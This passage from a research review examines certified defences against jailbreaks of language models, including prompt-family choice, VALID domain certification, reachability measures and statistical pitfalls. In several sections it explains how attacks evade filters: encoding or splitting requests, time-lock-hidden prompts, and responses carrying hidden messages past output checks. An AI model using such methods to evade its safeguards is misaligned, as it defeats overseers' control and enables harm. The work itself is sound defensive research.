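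Their experiments also show how easily an evaluator can mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. Against the perplexity filter on Llama-3-8B, a 100-step search succeeded for 88% of the requests. The success rate fell to 8% when the search ignored the filter, and to 9.3% when the search and the final test split the text into tokens differently. An evaluator who made either mistake could have reported that the filter stops more than 90% of attacks.

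### Holding out whole types of attack

Developers hope that a defence built on known attacks will also work on new ones. To check this, researchers can leave some types of attack out of training or calibration and test the defence on them only at the end.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried an early version of this with the deliberately narrow goal of stopping a model from helping anyone make a bomb. They trained GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench and produced three versions with different balances between safety and usefulness. All three withstood a collection of 321 known jailbreaks, as well as new prompts from PAIR, which closely resemble the training attacks.

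Training on the list gave the three versions some protection against two other types of attack, but the version that did best against one did worst against the other. A hand-written prompt of a kind missing from the training data succeeded every time before training, and 10%, 50% and 60% of the time afterwards. A search for suffixes also succeeded every time before training, and 97%, 51% and 0% of the time afterwards, with the versions in the same order.

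Five existing safety classifiers had a similar problem. All of them did well on the 321 known jailbreaks, but an attack written to deceive the classifiers themselves defeated all five.

More recent work applies the same test to statistical guarantees. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes a detector for attacks over several turns that sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which limits the error rate if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. One experiment calibrated the detector on 10 attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee sometimes failed, for example with one of the underlying classifiers, but the detector often performed well despite the change. All three held-out strategies build up gradually over a conversation, so the result may depend on how much they resemble the other 10.

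Qian, Cui and colleagues (*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, 2026) try to detect when attacks start coming from outside the known family. For each known attack method, they record the target model's internal activations on a set of prompts. They measure how far a new prompt lies from the typical activations for that method, and calculate the share of recorded prompts that lie at least as far away. A very small share suggests that the method did not produce the new prompt. The detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if no single known method explains them for three steps in a row.

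The detector recognised 45.8% of the unseen sources, where a source is one attack method applied to one model. A variant that uses the whole prompt history recognised 64.8%, but evidence from earlier attacks can affect its decisions for longer. Adding either to an existing defence caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Both detectors work on a stream of attack prompts and assume that many consecutive prompts come from the same source. After a switch to a new source, the ten-prompt version needs 12 new prompts before the old ones stop affecting its decision. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer may have it by then.

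## Guarantees that hold for every possible prompt

A certificate that covers only some prompts leaves some attacks outside it. One that covers all prompts closes this gap, but it can't guarantee that the system always refuses, because most prompts are harmless. It must instead guarantee that, whatever the user types, the system has at most a very small probability of writing certain texts. A system that refuses everything meets this condition, as does one that can only choose from a list of approved answers. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) describes a less drastic method for assistants with a narrow job, such as a health service's chatbot.

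### Domain certification and VALID

Emde and colleagues define two kinds of guarantee. An atomic certificate limits the probability that the system writes one particular output, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate applies a single limit, ε, to each output in a forbidden set.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model L is a large general model that reads the prompt x and writes a response y. The guide G is a small model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It never sees the prompt, and computes the probability G(y) of writing y from nothing. The system accepts a response of N tokens only if

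log₂ (L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where the operator chooses the threshold k. In other words, the main model may find the response at most 2^k times as probable per token, on average, as the guide does. If the response fails the test, the system draws another one, and it abstains after T failures.

The probability that the system returns y is then at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

On any single try, the system cannot return y if y fails the test for the given prompt. If y passes, the main model writes it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Adding up the T tries gives the bound, which holds for every prompt because the prompt doesn't appear in it.

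Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with made-up token probabilities. The table applies these probabilities to ten-token responses, with k = 2 and one try, so the test allows a ratio of at most 4 per token.

| | Permitted response | Forbidden response |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token | 2 | 10 |
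| Result | Accepted | Rejected |
| Bound for any prompt | 0.2^10 ≈ 10^-7 | 0.04^10 ≈ 10^-14 |

If an attacker found a prompt that made the main model write the forbidden response almost every time, the ratio for the whole response would be about 10^20. This is far above the limit of about 10^6, so the system would reject the response. The response can pass only if the prompt makes the main model very unlikely to write it. The probability that any of a million attempts would succeed is only about one in 100 million.

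The test can also reject a good answer because the main model is confident in it. If the prompt made the permitted response so obvious that the main model gave each token a probability of 0.5, the ratio would be 10 per token and the system would reject the response.

### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains, with guides much smaller than the main models.

| Permitted domain | Main model | Size of guide | Forbidden examples |
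|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews and the Bible, among others |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | Newsgroup posts on other subjects, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to questions on other subjects |

With k set so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of permitted samples, 95% of the forbidden samples in each of the three domains had a bound below 10^-10. The domain certificate is weaker because it depends on the worst sample in the forbidden collection. For medical questions, a limit of ε = 10^-5 meant rejecting 15% of permitted answers.

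They also measured how much certification lowers the score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. A question counted as correct if the main model chose the right option and the test accepted a full-length reference answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at ε = 10^-5 and 47.7% at ε = 10^-10. Extra tries reduce this loss. For thresholds above 2, five tries roughly halved the share of wrongly rejected answers and raised the bound only fivefold.

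### The choices that remain

With VALID, the operator chooses a set of forbidden outputs instead of a prompt family. Nobody can list every unwanted text, so Emde and colleagues compute ε over a finite collection of examples. They suggest including texts that an attacker would want or that could do harm, and leaving out harmless nonsense. An operator who doesn't want to pay for generating users' poetry might also include love poems.

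The result depends on how the researchers prepared the collection. For the medical tests, they removed answers that might also be medical, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on responses of at least ten tokens. In the newsgroup data, the most probable strings were meaningless repetitions, so they reported the 99.99th percentile of the likelihoods as the maximum. These decisions are reasonable, but each one removes possible worst cases, and a domain certificate depends on the worst case. An operator can run the guide on any new text to get an atomic bound for it, but the published ε does not cover that text.

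The guide's training text matters just as much. If it includes medical articles that discuss lethal doses, the guide will assign fairly high probability to sentences about lethal doses, and the bounds on them will be loose. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Because the guide isn't given the question, it also can't distinguish answers that fit the question from those that don't. For example, "once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but not to one about showering. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

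The largest gap in these guarantees is that each bound covers one exact string, while a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. If an answer has a billion possible wordings and each has a bound of 10^-10, the bounds still allow the system to give that answer 10% of the time. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the bounds over the whole forbidden set is intractable, but their example risk assessment treats the bound for one string as if it covered the set. They suggest ε ≈ 10^-9 for a service that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, if the operator can tolerate one response from the forbidden set per year. At that bound, a single string would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, but a set of 1,000 strings, each at the limit, could produce 315 forbidden responses a year.

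The same formula bounds the total probability of all forbidden responses of length N if G(y) is replaced with the guide's total probability of generating them. With k = 2 and N = 50 tokens, the multiplier 2^(kN) is about 10^30, so the bound is useful only if the guide's total probability is below 10^-30, which nobody could check by sampling.

These problems are smaller for a narrow assistant. A guide trained on tax articles will assign extremely low probability to instructions for making a weapon, because the two kinds of text have little in common. A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, military history, computer security and crime fiction. Its guide would have to be trained on those subjects too, and would then assign more probability to harmful text about them. It would also need to predict good answers on every subject nearly as well as the main model, or the system would reject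 too many of them. Even a narrow assistant can give harmful answers while staying on topic, as when a medical assistant explains how to misuse a medicine.

### Drawing out rare behaviour

VALID checks the response after the model has written it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training alone cannot protect a model against every prompt. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, P₋, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one, P₊, with weight 1 − α. A prompt s changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the next sentence comes from the badly behaved source become

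α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s).

An attacker therefore looks for a prompt that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence written by P₋ raises the logarithm of this ratio by more than β on average. They score behaviour from −1 to 1 and prove that a prompt of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the model's average score within ε of the badly behaved source's.

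The prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With ε = 0.1 and β = 5, the low end of the range estimated for Llama models, about five sentences are enough when α is one in a billion, and about nine are enough if training makes α a billion times smaller. Generating n responses and returning the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences to this length, or about 1.4 for a thousand responses.

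To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its sentences as a prompt for the original. They estimated that about three sentences would change the original model's behaviour, and it changed at a similar length. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiments covered only disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, and the theory applies only to the next sentence, so the results don't show that the same method would produce pages of dangerous instructions.

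Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires a source with a fixed weight that keeps behaving badly however long the text becomes. Their abstract is therefore too broad in stating that the result applies to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. For example, a model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, regardless of what came before, has no such source, and no prompt can make the behaviour more frequent. Real models respond strongly to context, so the assumption may be roughly right for them, but it has to be tested for each behaviour.

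Wolf and colleagues mention limiting prompt length as a possible safeguard, though a limit of a few sentences would make most systems useless. Removing the behaviour completely would also avoid the theorem, if anyone could verify that it was gone. They recommend controlling the model while it runs, which is more practical. VALID does this from outside the model, by testing its responses. A prompt that makes the main model likely to write a forbidden response also makes the test likely to reject it. VALID can then abstain, whereas a system that picks the best of n responses has to return one of them.

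### Measuring reachable harm

Kapoor and colleagues found that a model can still produce harmful responses to a prompt it appears to refuse safely. They call the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt "harmful reachability", and they also compute its highest value across all the prompts an attacker has tried. The table gives their results for 100 harmful requests, first as plain requests and then with 18 jailbreak templates.

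| Model | Harmful probability, plain request | Highest with 18 templates | Requests with a harmful response to any template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

A low value for the plain request did not predict a low value under attack. The two Qwen models had far lower values than Mistral-7B for the plain request but higher values under attack. Adding prompts to the list can raise the highest value but never lower it.

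The measurement is also approximate for each prompt. When Kapoor and colleagues used it to guide attacks, they followed at most the two most probable tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens. This produced up to 256 response openings, which a language model then judged. The discarded branches may contain more harmful responses, and eight tokens often show only whether a response starts to comply.

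The estimates are still informative. Kapoor and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 between the estimates and the share of harmful responses among 100 full samples per prompt, as labelled by a different judge. The measure also helped to find attacks against Qwen2.5-7B. An automated search guided by a judge succeeded in 33.3% of runs, and adding a second search guided by harmful reachability raised the combined success rate to 51.7%.

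### Filters that judge meaning

A filter that recognised harmful meaning in any form would make prompt families unnecessary. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why no such filter can be perfect. One is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory. It also allows a cautious filter that rejects every program it cannot verify, though such a filter would reject many harmless programs.

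Their argument about outputs applies to texts of limited length. They assume that the model can follow instructions to encode its response in any reversible way, and that the user may know how to decode it. An encoded harmful text is as harmful as the original to someone who can decode it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter has no information about which code the user has in mind, so it must forbid both texts or allow both. Since this holds for every such pair, the filter must forbid everything or allow everything.

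The conclusion depends on treating a text as forbidden whenever some code could turn it into a harmful one. A user would need to know a particular harmful text already to use a code that turns it into "Good morning". Practical codes have to work for texts the user doesn't yet know, and their output often looks like gibberish, which a filter can reject. A filter that also checks the prompt may detect the encoding instructions, and Glukhov and colleagues note that their strict result does not cover such filters.

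Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts is harder to stop. A user can request each part in a separate conversation and combine the answers afterwards, so no single prompt or response has to contain anything forbidden. In principle, a system with only two permitted answers could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. The user has to know which parts to request and how to combine them, which limits the threat in practice. Glukhov and colleagues suggest allowing only approved inputs and outputs where security matters most, although this makes the model far less useful and checking every combination could take too much computation.

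A certificate could instead limit how much a user learns over many questions. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the leak by how much more confident the user becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If the user's probability for that answer rises from p to q, the leak is q · ln(q/p). Their defence returns the model's response only some of the time and otherwise returns nothing useful. If the responses are independent, the limit for many questions is the sum of the limits for each one.

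Suppose one response could raise the user's confidence from 25% to 90%, a leak of about 1.15, and no response could leak more. To keep the total expected leak from ten questions below 0.1, each may leak 0.01 on average. The system can then return only 0.01/1.15 of its responses, or less than 1%, and it withholds the rest from honest users too. The guarantee covers every possible set of ten prompts, but the operator has to specify the forbidden questions and what attackers might already know. The operator must also know the largest leak that any possible question could cause, which is hard to establish for a real model.

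### Requests that a filter cannot detect in time

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some harmful prompts can be hidden from any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A small example starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can reduce the calculation to 2^4 = 16, while anyone else has to do the ten squarings in order. Real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and far more squarings.

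The attacker starts with a program that uses random numbers to write varied, innocent prompts. The attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must allow both or block both.

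The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model is built to look for hidden requests. Ball and colleagues agree that such a model is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial, including one used to steal over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, but the theorem shows only that some models can't be protected by a fast external filter. It doesn't show that any model in use is one of them, and a developer who trains a model has more control over it than the proof assumes.

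A filter could also reword prompts to destroy hidden messages. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if the message can survive the permitted rewordings, as a robust watermark would. They prove a similar result for filters on outputs, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. In that proof, however, a text counts as harmful because of a hidden message that no efficient filter can detect. They note that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

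VALID's bounds would still hold for a model that hides messages in its responses. The model could encode each message in any of a vast number of ordinary medical sentences, each of which could pass the test and stay within its own bound. The certificate would limit the probability of each sentence but not how often a hidden message gets through.

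## Grounds for choosing one family over another

A certificate can be correct and still be of little use, if the evaluator proved it over the wrong prompts. Five tests help to compare the reasons people give for choosing a family:

- coverage: the family contains the attacks that matter;
- correct refusal: the system ought to refuse every member;
- advance choice: the evaluator fixes the family before seeing any results;
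- checkability: other people can tell whether a prompt belongs to the family, or can draw samples from it;
- provability: someone can prove a useful statement over it.

When a certificate guarantees refusal, it matters whether the prompts in the family should be refused. A certificate that guarantees only that no response is harmful can also cover harmless prompts, because the system can still answer them.

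Researchers have proposed five main grounds for a choice, and none of them passes every test.

| Ground | Coverage | Correct refusal | Advance choice | Checkability | Provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do | Complete | No, most prompts are harmless | Yes | Yes | Limits on outputs only |
| What an attack costs | Cheap attacks | Depends on the attacks | No, costs change | Poor | Little |
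| What users send | Few attacks | No | For past traffic | By the operator only | Statistical bounds |
| What preserves meaning | All rewordings | Yes | Yes | Poor, people disagree | Only over a substitute |
| What the mathematics can handle | Narrow | At small sizes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What an attacker can do

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who cites security as a reason to study a set of rules for attackers should name at least one real system where those rules apply. They found that well over fifty papers on small changes to inputs used much the same rules. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would be limited to undetectable changes, and found no convincing example.

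A spammer can write a message from scratch in any form, as long as it delivers the advertisement. Similarly, someone who wants dangerous instructions can use any prompt that gets the model to provide them. Matching this freedom literally would require the family of all possible prompts, which passes the test of coverage but fails the test of correct refusal.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a simple check on any set of rules, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system makes a mistake. This works against refusals too. The Llama 2 filter that Kumar and colleagues used with erase-and-check missed 8% of the plain AdvBench requests. If an attacker has 20 plain requests that would serve equally well, and the filter misses each with that probability independently, at least one gets past it 81% of the time. A larger certified radius would not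 help, because the attacker adds no suffix.

### What an attack costs

Attackers usually prefer the easiest method that works. Papers on image classifiers often used the example of a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. By this reasoning, a family should cover the easiest attacks before harder ones.

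An attack's length in tokens is a poor guide to the effort it takes. In one set of tests, Chen and colleagues let their search try up to 512 candidates at each of 100 steps, or 51,200 in total, to find a 20-token suffix. Copying a role-play prompt of several hundred tokens from a website takes almost no effort. A small certified radius therefore rules out some attacks that take a lot of effort but leaves many of the easiest ones outside the family.

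Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, reject some researchers' use of the radius as a measure of the effort an attack requires, because a certificate can itself help an attacker. An attacker who learns that no change of up to three tokens will work can start with changes of four. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

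The effort an attack requires also changes over time. Once somebody publishes a working suffix, other users can copy it, so the prompt joins the family of low-effort attacks without any change to its text. Outsiders can't tell whether a prompt belongs to the family by reading it, and the evaluator can't fix the family for long. Effort is more useful for deciding which prompts to test first than for defining a family. It can also help identify defences outside the model, such as closing an account after the first detected attempt.

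### What users send

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of the 2018 paper and argued in a separate passage that researchers should approximate the conditions in which people will use a system. Assuming that attackers are never present is usually too optimistic, and assuming that they are always present is usually too pessimistic.

This turns the choice between two defences into a calculation. Suppose filter A makes mistakes on 1% of ordinary prompts and 50% of attacks, while filter B makes mistakes on 3% and 20%. If attacks make up a share a of all prompts, the two error rates are equal when

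1 + 49a = 3 + 17a,

where both sides are percentages. The solution is a = 0.0625, so B is better if attacks exceed 6.25% of prompts. Goodfellow gives a real case from image classification, in which a hardened model was worth using only if attackers of the stated kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another hardened model was never the best choice, whatever the share of attackers.

The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than letting one advertisement through, and an evaluator can weight mistakes differently to account for this. For refusals, one detailed answer about a biological weapon could outweigh thousands of unnecessary refusals, but people will disagree about the number.

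A sample of real traffic supports a statistical bound, though usually only the operator can collect the sample, because the conversations are private. The sample also describes only past traffic, and Gilmer and colleagues explain why this matters by asking whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers settle on a method that doesn't depend on the defence, their prompts follow a fixed distribution that a defender can sample and train on. If they study the defence and then adapt, there is no fixed distribution to sample. Last month's traffic is therefore a good basis for claims about careless users and copied jailbreaks, but a poor one for claims about attackers who respond to the new system.

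### What preserves the meaning

A family that contained every way of making the same harmful request, and nothing else, would do well on both coverage and correct refusal, but it is difficult to define. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why a distance cannot easily define such a family.

Suppose a distance always placed two prompts of the same kind, harmful or harmless, closer together than two prompts of different kinds. A filter could then store one example of each kind and label every new prompt without error by matching it to the nearer example. Building such a distance is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect filter, and an operator who already had a perfect filter would have little use for the distance.

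With an imperfect distance, there may be no good radius. For example, if distance is measured in word edits from the request "write a fake prescription", then "report a fake prescription" is one edit away and harmless, while "forge a doctor's order for opioids" is five edits away and harmful. Any radius from 1 to 4 includes the harmless prompt and misses the harmful one, and any larger radius includes both. The limit K − 1 for token replacements keeps refusal correct in such cases but reduces coverage.

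Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One classifier had a certificate that it would label 87% of the test images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 images by hand within this limit, trying to turn each digit into a different one. The classifier agreed with human readers on only 12% of the altered images. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the original label for images that people now read as another digit.

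Their impossibility argument concerns a distance that is right for all inputs. A rule that is right only near a particular request may be easier to find, and Casadio and colleagues look for one by fitting regions to rewordings of one sentence. A practical reason they give to keep trying is that several proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Users can ask in countless ways, including "Am i texting to a real human?", so in theory full compliance means recognising the question in all of them. A family based on spelling changes would not match such a duty.

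Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, doubt that anyone can specify general similarity of meaning precisely enough for a proof. They wrote about images, where a second neural network could measure the similarity. An attacker might then find an input that both networks get wrong, which is a deliberate version of the circularity that arises when a model judges paraphrases. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that some of the best available measures of similarity used the same kind of network they were meant to test.

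### What the mathematics can handle

Researchers sometimes choose a family because they can prove something about it. Chen and colleagues say they studied attacks found by optimisation because that setting is "the most amenable to formal worst-case analysis". This is a reasonable way to choose a research problem, but it gives an operator no reason to think that attackers will stay inside the family.

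A certificate can also lose most of its value when the attacker's changes are limited by a different measure. Cullen and colleagues calculate the loss for images. A 224 × 224 pixel image in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a certificate covers all changes whose squares add up to at most 1, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If an attacker may change every number by the same amount, the certificate covers only changes of up to 1/388 each, which is less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

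In a prompt of fixed length with padding at the end, adding one word at the front moves every later word by one position. This single insertion can count as a replacement at nearly every position, so a certificate for a few replacements may not cover it.

An evaluator also has to decide which prompt to centre the family on. The certificates for AdvBench start from requests already known to be harmful. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that checks each input as it arrives and returns an answer only if every nearby input gets the same one. This ensures that a small change by an attacker has not altered the answer, but Cullen and colleagues stress that the answer may have been wrong before any change. If a filter mislabels a fluent jailbreak as safe, a certificate with a radius of two tokens around that jailbreak guarantees that the filter also labels every prompt within that radius as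 safe.

### The debate over simple families

Defenders of simple families argue that stated limits make a defence testable, not that real attackers obey them. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued in 2019 that a defence can be tested scientifically only if it has a stated threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, either no experiment can refute the claim that the defence works, or a trivial one can. They also argued that an attack outside the stated limits may show that a defence has little practical value, but does not break it. The fluent jailbreaks in the 2026 audit are attacks of this kind.

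Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small changes a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. They add that the methods can carry over to other kinds of change. For example, rotating a photograph changes nearly every pixel, but researchers can describe the rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles.

A small family of prompts can serve as a minimal requirement for a worst-case certificate whenever it lies inside the realistic family, because any failure on the small family is also a failure on the realistic one. But success on the small family doesn't guarantee success on the rest. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier that other researchers had repeatedly failed to defeat within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell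 to 0%. They could also fool it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts.

According to the same paper, the inventors of the small-change problem intended it as a toy problem whose solution might help with others. In practice, the best solutions optimised the chosen measure directly and did not seem to generalise, and many defences made more mistakes on unaltered images. The case for starting with simple families is therefore weaker than it was when the problem was new, unless researchers also check whether progress carries over.

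For language models, Rando and colleagues still favour formal problems with clear limits, such as jailbreaks confined to a prefix of fixed length. They accept loosely defined problems for showing a real danger, but think that understanding why defences fail requires a problem on which progress can be measured. They ask authors to state which of these purposes they have. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise recommends measurable sub-problems, as a complement to broader assessment. Under this distinction, a certificate over three replaced tokens can be good science without being a security claim.

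Chaudhary and colleagues call small-change families and word lists toy specifications, unsuitable for systems with so many public uses. Because some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs, they would let users declare any distribution and bound the probability of failure over it. They designed Lumos so that safety researchers and policymakers who are not engineers can inspect the declared distribution. They report that language models can write correct Lumos programs without being shown examples.

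Defining the prompt distribution with a program greatly improves checkability and provability, but coverage still depends on whoever writes the program. Chaudhary and colleagues rightly present easy modification as an advantage when threats change, but it also makes it easier to try many distributions and report the one that makes the model look best.

### Choosing after seeing the results

Suppose an evaluator calculates 20 independent certificates, each with 95% confidence. The chance that all are true may be as low as 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves up to a 64% chance that at least one is false. If the evaluator publishes only the best result, it may well be false.

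For example, suppose a system fails on exactly 1% of prompts in each of 20 distributions, and an evaluator draws 300 prompts from each. For any one distribution, there is a 4.9% chance that the evaluator sees no failures and certifies a failure rate below 0.994%, which is slightly too low. The chance of this happening for at least one of the 20 distributions is 63%.

The correction that Jawad and colleagues make for repeated tries works here too. It uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several statements is false is at most the sum of their separate chances. For 95% confidence in all 20 certificates together, each needs 99.75%, since 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This holds even if the certificates are not independent. To certify a failure rate below 1% from a run without failures, the evaluator then needs 597 prompts per distribution instead of 299.

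The correction has to count every distribution the evaluator tried, including the unpublished ones. It also doesn't allow the evaluator to redefine a family to fit results already collected. Suppose a test of 300 prompts produces six failures, all among the 30 prompts in translation. If the evaluator then excludes translation and reuses the other 270 responses, the usual formula gives a failure rate of at most 1.1%. But the evaluator excluded translation because of the failures, so the stated confidence no longer applies. A fresh sample from the narrower distribution would make the statistics valid again, though readers would still need to know about the exclusion.

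A valid certificate can mislead if the evaluator chooses the family after seeing the results. The proof for erase-and-check involves no sampling error for a union bound to correct, but an evaluator could still try suffixes, rewordings and translations and then publish only the theorem about suffixes. Choosing the weights after seeing the results can mislead in the same way, as in the earlier example with three types of prompt. A higher confidence level does not correct for this selection, so the evaluator has to choose in advance or publish everything.

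### Partial remedies

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single radius by reporting a curve of results for every radius. With masking, this does not reduce confidence, because the evaluator estimates one number for each seed, p_A, and derives the results for all radii from it. If the estimate holds, the whole curve for that seed holds too. The radius at which harmless prompts enter the family should be marked on the curve.

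A curve still shows only one kind of change. For erase-and-check, certified accuracy is the same at every erase length, so a curve of false alarms against erase length would be more informative. Distributions have no such natural curve, since adding prompts to a distribution can raise or lower the average failure rate.

Another option is to bound the failure rate separately for each type of prompt and report the largest bound, which avoids having to agree on how to weight the types. But it is hard to decide how finely to divide the prompts. The next table assumes 1,500 prompts in total, no failures, and 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once.

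| Number of types | Prompts per type | Confidence for each type | Upper bound on the worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 300 | 99% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 30 | 99.9% | 20.6% |
| 500 | 3 | 99.99% | 95.4% |

Dividing prompts into finer types makes an average less likely to mask a weakness, but the bounds soon become useless. The approach also leaves out any type that nobody thought to name. Holding out some types during training can partly make up for this, but Gilmer and colleagues, who suggested it in 2018, did not expect it to stop an intelligent adversary.

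Publishing the program that generates the prompts lets other people draw their own samples, as Chaudhary and colleagues do with Lumos. It also lets developers train on the same distribution. If they do, the certificate remains true, but success on those prompts is weaker evidence that the model resists other attacks. Keeping the whole program secret is hard to reconcile with the principle, which Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, that an attacker should be assumed to know how a system works. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it. The random numbers that select the test prompts meet both conditions. An evaluator can publish the program, wait until the developer has finalized the system, and then draw the numbers.

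*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proposes a certificate that specifies which results count as equivalent. The method is for code-writing systems that turn a prompt into a specification, generate a program, check it and decide whether to accept it. For each stage, the certificate includes an observer, which is a rule for which features of a result to record. Two results are equivalent if their records match.

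A small example with sorting programs shows how much the observer matters. Priami ran six programs on all 121 lists of up to four numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. Some correct programs returned a sorted copy, while another sorted the original list itself. These programs were equivalent when the observer recorded only the returned list, but not when it also recorded what happened to the original. A certificate based on the first observer is valid only for questions about the returned list.

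The certificate then limits how differently the system can treat equivalent inputs. If two prompts differ by at most ε at the start, and stage i adds a difference of at most η_i, the probability of any final outcome that the observer can distinguish differs by at most

ε + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_n.

This could be applied to refusals. If a system refuses a plain request with probability 0.99, and the total difference for equivalent wordings is at most 0.02, then it refuses every equivalent wording with probability at least 0.97. Stability alone is not enough, since a system that answers a harmful request in every wording is also stable.

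The limits η_i must hold for all equivalent inputs, which sampling cannot establish. Priami uses a union bound to estimate the differences for a finite list of tested pairs. With two outcomes, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence overall, the formula requires 4,061 responses to each prompt for one pair and 6,457 for 20 pairs. The paper then substitutes the measured differences into the general theorem, which is valid only if the tested pairs include the worst one, so an untested rewording could still behave differently.

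To check the equivalence rule itself, Priami recommends testing near misses as well as rewordings. A near miss is a prompt with a small, deliberate change of meaning. For refusals, "report a fake prescription" would be a near miss for "write a fake prescription". If the rule treats the two as equivalent, it is too coarse. The evidence so far comes from the sorting example and simulated probabilities, not from tests on a language model.

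### Official requirements

General standards leave the choice of prompts to the organisation. Cullen and colleagues discuss two, the international information security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST. By their description, both call for continuous monitoring and assessment of many kinds of risk, but neither requirement sets a prompt family, a distribution or a radius. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a small organisation may be able to satisfy an auditor just by recording certificates. If so, it could pass an audit with a certificate that covers very few relevant attacks.

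The proposed disclosure laws that Casadio and colleagues discuss come closer to defining a family, because they cover every question with a certain meaning, but they do not specify how a developer should decide which questions have that meaning. MLCommons' rules for selecting attacks for its jailbreak benchmark are more specific, but they apply to a test on known attacks and do not specify what a certificate must cover.

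Chaudhary and colleagues cite a 2025 document from Amazon as evidence that large companies have begun to use statistical certification in their evaluations. Companies that adopt the method still have to choose which prompts to include. Cullen and colleagues want certificates to come with an explanation of their limits, including the attacker, the size of the permitted changes and the data. They worry that a buyer who hears only that a system has a guarantee may neglect other security measures.
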